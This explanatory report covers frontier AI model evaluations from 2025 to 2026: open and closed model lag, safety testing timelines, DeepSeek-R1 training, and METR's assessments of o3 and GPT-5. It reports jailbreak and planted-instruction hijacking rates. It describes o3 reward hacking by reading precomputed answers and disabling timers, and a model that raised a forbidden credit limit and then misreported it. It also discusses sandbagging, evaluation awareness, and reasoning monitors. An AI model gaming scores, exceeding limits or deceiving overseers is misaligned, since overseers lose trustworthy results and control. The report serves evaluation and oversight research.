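In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals), compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. DeepSeek's models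 repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation by saying that "American AI dominates". Eric Hartford, a developer of uncensored models, called the evaluation a political hit piece. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford points out that the evaluation found no backdoor or spyware, that a model running on a user's own machine sends nothing to China, and that outsiders cannot check CAISI's private benchmarks. He also complains that CAISI didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models.

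Hartford is right about Lutnick's framing and about where the data goes. But hijacking is also a danger on a private server, because an agent that follows a planted instruction can email the owner's passwords to an attacker. And CAISI did include one open model from another company, gpt-oss.

CAISI's later reports are harder to dismiss as propaganda because some of their findings favour the Chinese models. In May 2026 CAISI found that DeepSeek-V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier and roughly as capable as GPT-5, although DeepSeek's own results suggested it matched models only two months old. DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 100% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another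 language, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

Brand and Lambert objected that three benchmarks explain most of the gap: PortBench, a hacking test that CAISI ran only in part and extrapolated, and a set of abstract puzzles that CAISI scored in its own way. CAISI's scoring method supports their point, because it counted five fields equally and the hacking test and the puzzles were each the only benchmark in their field. Together with PortBench, they made up half of the result. However, CAISI had committed to the benchmarks in advance, and developers can't train for a test they have never seen. Brand and Lambert also argue that CAISI's simple setup underrates models that work best inside dedicated coding software. Lambert thinks the true gap is larger than Brand does.

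CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more favourable. It calls GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, probably the most capable open model at that time. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model, and it refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits without an openly malicious purpose. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, also saw no refusals when it gave the model offensive hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI tested only what users can get through prompts, so its results are a lower limit on what someone could do after retraining the model.

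### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open model lagged the best closed model by an average of four months. The average gap was 8 points on an index calculated from benchmark scores, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. To measure the lag, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples.

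The 5% rule is generous to open models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, which is lower than the 153.5 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. But their uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the rule probably treats the two models as equal. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives a separate lag for hacking ability, which was six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026. AISI had found a shorter lag for GLM-5.2 in July, using 70 short tasks and several simulated company networks. AISI measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025.

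| Evaluator | What it measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | general capability | best available each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | general capability | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| CAISI | general capability | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | hacking | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| AISI | hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on simulated networks |
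| Epoch AI | hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models have errors in both directions. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their makers optimise more for public ones, and that closed laboratories may hold back their best models. Both would mean the true gap is larger than estimated. AISI, however, made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and thinks it slightly underrated them.

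All of these estimates also measure the time from one release to another. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 was finished 218 days before its release. During such a wait, an open rival can catch up with a model the public hasn't seen, so longer safety testing at a closed laboratory makes its measured lead smaller.

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models catch up twice as fast with each new kind of model. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1, the first reasoning model. In the current period of agents, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 but 6 months to match GPT-5.2, which is well over half of 8.5. Three periods are weak evidence for a law. Epoch AI's own figure for the average lag rose slightly, from three months (2023 to October 2025) to four months (2026).

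Developers of models with downloadable weights may be catching up partly by distilling closed models, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, believes that Moonshot distilled Claude but that this explains only some of Kimi K3's ability, and guesses that Kimi K3 is about six months behind the frontier.

### Safeguards with an expiry date

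If only closed models have a dangerous skill, their makers' safeguards can keep most people from misusing it. Once an open model has the same skill, anyone determined to misuse it can switch to that model. Safeguards on closed models therefore delay misuse, and the lag between closed and open models is a rough estimate of how long. AISI describes this period as a chance for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses first.

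The time is useful only if they finish. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working one-click attacks on Firefox, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Cost is not a great obstacle. AISI estimates that a long attempt to attack a simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4 Pro.

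An average lag can also mislead about a particular skill. In April 2026 the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and AISI warned that its lag figures do not predict when open models will match them. Kimi K3 had still not matched them in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 exploit-building tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. But in one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

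Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argues that a ban on open models would be impossible to enforce and that governments should prepare for powerful models without guardrails. A ban in one country would do little about copies made elsewhere. The difficulty of enforcement is a weaker argument against testing a model before its weights are released, because the laboratory can still decide not to release them.

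### Testing before the weights go out

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025, a few days before the planned launch, to run more safety tests. Sam Altman explained that weights can't be pulled back once they are out. OpenAI then fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible, as it feared others might. It used reinforcement learning to train the model on hacking challenges and, with a web browser, on tasks related to creating biological threats. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's threshold for "High" risk in both fields. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of existing open models. OpenAI released the weights on 5 August.

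This is a much better test for an open model than counting refusals, because it measures what the model can do once its safeguards are removed. It has two weaknesses. Attackers will have better training methods and tools in later years, when the weights will still be available. And if every laboratory asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than those already public, small increases in danger can add up to a large one.

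Chinese laboratories have started to launch models before publishing their weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service 11 days before the planned release of its weights, and AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment four days before that planned release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was good at finding and exploiting security flaws. ilSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* relays Z.ai's claim that the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 real software projects. The licence released with the weights required hosting companies with over $10 billion in revenue to pass a safety review, but criminals would ignore such a clause. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox came after the two weeks of extra work.

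Z.ai promises to release the weights of GLM-5.4 once its safety work is complete, but gives no date. Xataka calls safety the official argument and suspects a commercial motive, since customers must pay for a subscription in the meantime. Both motives may be real. OpenAI gave both safety and commercial reasons for offering GPT-3 only through an API.

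## o1, DeepSeek-R1 and o3: models trained to reason

Until 2024, laboratories made their models more capable mainly by pretraining larger ones on more text. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model. OpenAI made it more capable by using reinforcement learning to improve its chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers.

Writing out its reasoning helps a model because a transformer does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token, however hard the question is. A model that answers immediately has only a few tokens' worth of computation to find the answer. If it writes a thousand tokens first, it gets a thousand more passes through its layers, and each pass can use the tokens already written. Google had already improved PaLM's results by putting worked steps in the prompt, but o1 learned during training which steps tend to lead to correct answers.

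### o1 and the two kinds of compute

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the best American high school students. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | One answer per problem | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 56.7 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 83.3 |

(Elsewhere in the same post, OpenAI gives GPT-4o's average as 12%.) When a separate scoring program picked the best of 1,000 answers, o1 reached 93%. But users got o1-preview, an early version, in September and could not yet try the model with the highest scores.

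On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, o1 scored 77%, compared with 51% for GPT-4o. It also beat the experts with PhDs whom OpenAI had recruited. On MMLU, a broader set of exam questions, o1 improved on GPT-4o by less than three points. Raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

OpenAI also published two charts showing that o1's accuracy on AIME rose smoothly with the compute used in reinforcement learning and with the compute used to answer. The compute axes are logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer* warns that the two axes probably have very different scales. A company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training, which it does once, but far less on each answer.

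The amount of compute a model uses to answer can greatly affect its score in a programming contest. OpenAI trained o1 further on programming and entered the resulting model in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it could submit 50 attempts at each of six problems. It scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. It would have averaged 156 if OpenAI had chosen the 50 attempts at random from those the model wrote. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

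This complicates safety testing, because a test measures what a model can do with a certain amount of compute, and someone who pays for more attempts or longer reasoning may get better results. METR tested o1-preview from 3 to 9 September, finishing three days before the launch. It found the model no more capable than the best public models but could not confidently put an upper limit on its abilities.

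Reasoning also made the model harder to misuse, because OpenAI could train it to apply the company's safety rules as it reasoned. On a set of difficult requests that included jailbreaks, 93% of o1-preview's answers were safe, compared with 71% of GPT-4o's.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

OpenAI said little about how it trained o1. DeepSeek released the weights of a comparable model on 20 January 2025 and described how it trained the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

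DeepSeek started from the pretrained base of DeepSeek-V3 and first made an experimental model called R1-Zero, without showing it any human examples of reasoning. The training questions had answers that software could check. A short template told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. Two rules, with equal weight, set the reward:

- **Accuracy:** the final answer matches the reference answer, or the program passes a set of tests.
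- **Format:** the reasoning is between the right markers.

DeepSeek did not reward the content of the reasoning. It excluded mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. It also did not use a reward model like InstructGPT's for these questions, because it had found that in long training runs a model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then compared each answer's reward with those of the others:

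Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards. Suppose four answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other twelve get 0. (If all 16 have the right format, the format reward makes no difference.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.

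If only one of the 16 answers is correct, it gets a score of 3.87, so a rare success on a hard question has a large effect. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, there is no difference to learn from. The method therefore needs questions that the model sometimes gets right.

Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, usually needs a second model of similar size to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. This prediction is especially difficult when the model may later correct what it has written. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same question, which saves memory and computation. It still penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy, but DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could become very different from the model it started as.

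Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek presents this as reasoning the model developed by itself, since nobody had taught it to check its work.

That is true of the reinforcement learning, but the base model had probably seen such reasoning before. Its pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, which caused a jump in both length and accuracy. The word "wait" became common at about the same time, so the higher limit may explain part of that too.

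### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read, sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and was poor at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek made R1 in four stages to fix this:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning. Most of these were correct answers from R1-Zero that people and DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten to be readable.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language.
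3. It collected about 600,000 correct worked answers, mostly from the resulting model, and added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. It then fine-tuned the original base on all of them.
4. It ran another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, adding reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness in the last 400. DeepSeek kept this part short because with longer use the reward kept rising while programming scores fell.

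The table compares the results with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model made from the same base, and with OpenAI's December 2024 version of o1. The o1 scores come from OpenAI.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
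| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% | not given |

The gains were largest where software could check answers quickly. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on real software projects because the tests took too long to run, and R1's gain there was modest.

Making the reasoning readable lowered the model's scores. After the first stage, it scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero, and the second stage raised this to 74.0%. In a separate experiment, rewarding a smaller model for keeping to one language slightly lowered its programming scores. A laboratory that cares only about scores therefore has some reason to let the reasoning become unreadable.

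### Several models from one base

R1 came out the month after DeepSeek-V3. Training R1-Zero and R1 and preparing their data took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what V3 took. On the 512 chips DeepSeek used, this was less than 12 days of computing, while training V3 on the same number of chips would have taken more than seven months. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost comes to $294,000, excluding earlier experiments with a smaller model.

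These hours also suggest that Epoch AI's estimate of 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP for the main round of reinforcement learning was too high. Even if the chips had spent all 147,000 hours on that round, they would have had to run at over three-quarters of their peak speed to reach that total. They ran at about 23% of peak during V3's training.

A laboratory can reuse a pretrained base many times. DeepSeek started from V3's base for R1-Zero and for the first and third stages of R1. It also fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on its 800,000 examples and released them. InstructGPT had already improved on GPT-3 without a new pretraining run. With reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a laboratory can train the same base again whenever it has more problems, a better training method or more compute.

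OpenAI previewed o3 on 20 December 2024, three months after o1-preview, and released it on 16 April 2025 together with a smaller model, o4-mini. *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that OpenAI had increased both its reinforcement learning compute and the amount of reasoning the model does when answering about tenfold, and that performance was still improving. Outsiders can't check whether o3 has the same pretrained base as o1.

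At the preview, which Simon Willison covered live on his blog, o3 scored 75.7% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI with less compute and 87.5% with more. The best o1 result had been 32%. By April, o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME when it could run Python code, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models reason with images and tools*. OpenAI had used the AIME to introduce o1 seven months earlier, and the exam was now nearly useless as a benchmark.

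On questions about people, o3 made up answers 33% of the time, twice o1's rate, though it also answered more questions correctly (59%, compared with 47%). OpenAI noted that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong.

### The reports of shortened testing

On 11 April 2025, five days before o3's release, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given testers just days to evaluate its models, compared with six months for GPT-4. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report cited eight people familiar with the matter, and TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) identifies them as OpenAI staff or outside testers. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," said a current tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

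The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two specific complaints. OpenAI had promised to test how dangerous its models could become if someone fine-tuned them for purposes such as making biological weapons, but the *Financial Times* reported that it had done this only with older, weaker models. Testers also often received checkpoints, versions saved before training is complete. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test these instead of the model released to the public.

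In its reply, OpenAI pointed to automation and said that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. It said that there was no agreed standard for tests involving fine-tuning and that it followed best practice. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI had also invited outside safety researchers to apply by 10 January 2025 for early access to its next models, although its *Early access for safety testing* says this did not replace its formal tests.

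OpenAI's system card for o3 addresses part of the criticism. OpenAI tested "helpful-only" versions, trained not to refuse, and ran a final set of automated tests on the models it planned to launch. It gave outside testers both early checkpoints and launch candidates. It concluded that o3 was below its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. But it said several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

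METR's evaluation, the main outside test of how well o3 could work on its own, covered only earlier checkpoints. How much that matters depends on what the remaining training changed. R1's last training stage barely changed its AIME score but raised its Codeforces rating from 1,746 to 2,029. A checkpoint may therefore nearly match the final model in one skill and be clearly weaker in another. OpenAI could compare the two versions of o3, but METR had to rely on OpenAI's account of how they compared.

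METR had more time for its evaluation than the "days" the *Financial Times* reported. OpenAI says the evaluation lasted 15 days, while miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes METR as saying "only three weeks". The figures agree if OpenAI counted working days. The *Financial Times* report could still be right, because its sources may have been describing other tests.

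### What METR found

METR estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half, longer than any other public model's and longer than METR had forecast from past trends. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) later put it at about 110 minutes. METR did not think o3 posed a significant risk of catastrophe, but it warned that tests of a fully trained model can give only limited assurance.

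METR also found that in about 1% of all attempts, o3 tried to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In one example from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already calculated, and returned that. It also disabled part of the timing, so it appeared to run almost instantly.

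The rate varied widely between tasks. Reward hacking occurred in 0.7% of runs on METR's general task set but was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, or about 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR's best guess is that reward hacking was more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the scoring code, although those tasks may also have been harder.

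Misunderstanding doesn't explain most of this cheating. After o3 proposed the graphics-chip trick, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, METR told the model not to cheat, and it still planned to in most of 20 runs. When the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences, the model planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR acknowledges that the scenario was somewhat contrived, so the model might behave differently if the stakes seemed real. People who take METR's tests are paid for good scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in this way.

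Reinforcement learning on checkable answers probably encourages such cheating, because it rewards whatever passes the check. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because a model could exploit them, but o3 shows that a model can learn to exploit ordinary test software too. Cheating also makes capability tests less reliable, because a successful cheat looks like a very high score. METR counted the cheats it found as failures, though it thinks it may have missed many.

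Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found related behaviour. In one test, it gave either o3 or o4-mini 100 computing credits and told the model not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and later told an administrator that it had stayed within the original one. Apollo thought such scheming was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm but could cause smaller harms if models were not monitored.

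### Reading the reasoning

A test score shows whether a model succeeded, but a chain of thought can also show how and why. ARC had already learned from GPT-4's notes in the TaskRabbit test, but GPT-4 wrote them because ARC had instructed it to. Reasoning models write such text by default and rely on it to solve hard problems, so it is more likely to include the important steps.

Evaluators could use o3's raw reasoning to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. METR saw no sign of this in o3's outputs, but the answers alone would not necessarily reveal it. OpenAI doesn't show the raw reasoning to users. When it launched o1, the company said it wanted to monitor the model's reasoning for signs of manipulation, and so could not train that reasoning to follow company policy. It did not want users to see the unfiltered reasoning, and it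 also cited competitive advantage.

METR and OpenAI later found a way round this. METR wrote instructions for an AI monitor that looks for reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on the reasoning from 2,752 of METR's past requests to o3. OpenAI then gave METR the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 others chosen at random. METR confirmed that the monitor had found real reasoning about cheating, though the text was terse and often not in full sentences. This method let an outside evaluator check a model's reasoning without the laboratory handing over all of it. METR used a similar review before GPT-5's release, and its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the review helped METR judge that deliberate underperformance was unlikely.

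In April 2026, OpenAI added measurements of o3's reasoning to the model's system card. A monitor with access to the reasoning was substantially better at detecting problems than one with access only to actions and final answers, and longer reasoning generally made detection easier. When OpenAI told o3 to write its long chains of thought in a particular way, it did so only about 1% of the time. This suggests that o3 would have had trouble disguising its reasoning.

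The method could stop working if laboratories punish a model whenever a monitor catches it planning to cheat. METR warns that the model may then learn to cheat without writing the plan down. METR would rather use the monitor to find flaws in the scoring software and fix them, which takes more work than adding a penalty.

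## GPT-5 and its successors up to GPT-5.6

While OpenAI was developing o1 and o3, it was training GPT-4.5, a much larger model, by the older method of adding more pretraining. It released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. According to The Information, OpenAI had intended the model to be GPT-5, but the results fell short.

### GPT-4.5: a large model with a short life

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Even the low estimates give 86 million chip-hours, 31 times what DeepSeek reported for V3. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at typical utilisation this comes to roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

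Sam Altman called GPT-4.5 a "giant, expensive model", and OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Like GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 answered without reasoning first. Reviewers mostly found it a modest improvement. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI was dismayed to find it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic.

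On 14 April, less than seven weeks after the launch, OpenAI told developers that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API. It did so on 14 July and recommended GPT-4.1 instead.

### Several models under one name

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The fast model succeeded GPT-4o and the reasoning model succeeded o3. The choice depends on the question's type and difficulty, whether it needs tools such as web search, and instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router on evidence from use, including how often people switch models by hand.

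A score for "GPT-5" therefore depends on which model produced it. The safety tests below mostly concern the reasoning model, which developers could choose directly. In ChatGPT, the router often selected the model. It broke on the first day, and Altman said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

With GPT-5, OpenAI tried to fix two faults of o3. One was that o3 sometimes claimed to have done things it hadn't. In training, OpenAI gave GPT-5 impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. In one test, which asked about images that had been removed, o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time and GPT-5 9%. On programming tasks with a hidden obstacle, the rate was 47% for o3 and 17% for GPT-5. In a sample of conversations representative of real use, a monitor reading the chain of thought flagged 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive and 2.1% of GPT-5's.

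The other fault was that training a model either to comply or to refuse works badly when a request could be innocent or malicious. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 to judge whether its answer was safe, so it might explain some biology in general terms but leave out laboratory details. OpenAI also treated the model as "High" risk for biological and chemical weapons, which required extra safeguards. It called this a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe harm.

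### Did GPT-5 take less compute than GPT-4.5?

Before GPT-5, each whole-number GPT had taken about 100 times as much training compute as the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 broke the pattern. Epoch AI is unsure of the exact figures but thinks GPT-4.5 very likely took more compute than GPT-5.

Most earlier models had about 100 times as much pretraining as post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods let a lab cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. For example, if GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, the new methods would give an equally good model for $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, about a ninth of the total cost. OpenAI could then spend more on post-training and surpass GPT-4.5 for less money overall.

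This explains how a cheaper model could be better, but OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and good training problems take time to collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead in programming, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023.

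The tenfold saving is the weakest part of the argument. Epoch AI bases it on limited data and says it varies between benchmarks. The dollar figures are only illustrative, since Epoch AI's guess for GPT-4.5 is a little under $500 million. The claim also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 may well have taken more compute overall. If a larger model wrote some of GPT-5's training text, it is unclear whether to count that model's compute too.

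Transformer also cites a shortage of chips. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and continuing the old pattern with a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used around half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users. The shortage makes the conclusion more plausible, but Transformer's account isn't independent confirmation because it relies heavily on Epoch AI's analysis.

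According to Epoch AI, most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. If that is right, training compute had become a poor guide to which model was better.

### Was GPT-5 a disappointment?

Altman had promised "PhD-level" abilities, and GPT-5 disappointed many people. Grace Huckins wrote in MIT Technology Review that it was "above all else, a refined product". Others took the release as a sign that AI progress was slowing, a view that Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* attributes to inflated expectations.

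How much GPT-5 improved depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Epoch AI found that GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The second gain was smaller but took less time. The last column below shows the time between releases divided by the number of doublings in time horizon.

| Step | Time between releases | Growth in time horizon | Time per doubling |
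|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 33.5 months | 36 times | 6.5 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 months | 25 times | 6.2 months |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 3.7 months | 1.5 times | 6.3 months |

By this measure, progress did not slow down. GPT-5 looked like a small step because people compared it with o3, which was less than four months old. (The close agreement in the last row is partly luck. With METR's later figure of 110 minutes for o3, the gain over o3 would be only 1.2 times.)

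If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, users would have seen the whole 25-fold gain at once. At a rate of one doubling about every six months, seven weeks brings a gain of only about 20%. Seven weeks is also the median time a model has stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index since early 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The top model changed 17 times in that period.

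The complaint that OpenAI was no longer clearly ahead holds up better. Wildeford notes in *GPT-5* that the model was about level with Google's and xAI's models on hard science questions and failed to beat xAI's Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. It advanced on FrontierMath, but only in line with the trend.

The time horizon also measures only software tasks, and GPT-5's progress was uneven. It improved little on o3 for some of the dangers that evaluators worry about most. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found the two models about equally capable in biology. OpenAI's own hacking tests showed little difference between them, although the security company Pattern Labs found that GPT-5 solved several challenges that o3 had failed.

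### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

OpenAI says more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) puts the longest continuous access for any outside evaluator at between two and three weeks. Outside testers received early checkpoints of the reasoning model. SecureBio also tested a version trained not to refuse, but that version was dated 26 July, 12 days before release.

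METR worked on GPT-5 for three weeks, and miclchen describes its access as apparently the longest on record for a recent model. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4.5 hours. From this and other evidence, it concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to:

- make AI researchers more than ten times as fast
- mislead its developers about its abilities or sabotage their work
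- copy itself to other computers and survive there without human help

METR thought that all three conclusions would still hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

METR could read GPT-5's reasoning in some tests. It ran an AI monitor on 789 attempts and found no clear sign that the model was hiding its abilities. But GPT-5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested and changed its approach. In one case it correctly named METR and the task.

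For the rest, METR relied on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about the model's training. OpenAI said it had not suppressed relevant abilities or put direct pressure on the model to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. It also said it knew of no technique that would drastically improve the model's performance and no evidence against METR's main results. An outsider can't check these statements without the training records, but METR thought the answers made its conclusions much more reliable than those of its earlier pre-release tests. That seems fair, because a company that has answered a specific question in writing has more to lose if the answer proves false.

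METR also pointed out that its tests came too late for the dangers it was studying. A model able to sabotage research or escape could do so while OpenAI was using it internally, and a thief could steal the model before release.

### Six point releases in eleven months

| Release | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | adapts how long it reasons to the question |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | better at office work, such as spreadsheets and long documents |
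| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | a programming model, and the first that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for hacking |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | brought the Codex model's programming skills into the general model; can operate a computer |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | much better at hacking and long programming tasks |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026, after a limited launch | three sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna |

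OpenAI also released variants. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, came out on 19 November 2025. GPT-5.5 Pro was GPT-5.5 with more computation for each answer, and OpenAI mostly relied on GPT-5.5's safety results for it.

METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how little time a point release can leave. METR dates the main events:

- **4 November:** METR gets an early checkpoint.
- **7 November:** It gets a second checkpoint.
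- **10 November:** OpenAI answers the most important of METR's questions.
- **11 November:** OpenAI says the second checkpoint is the final one.
- **12 November:** OpenAI says a bug may have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests.
- **14 November:** METR sends OpenAI a draft of its report.

METR calls this a two-week evaluation. But it collected the published results, except those on the early checkpoint, after the notice about the bug, at most a week before the launch. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. It says it did not independently verify OpenAI's answers and assumed they were true.

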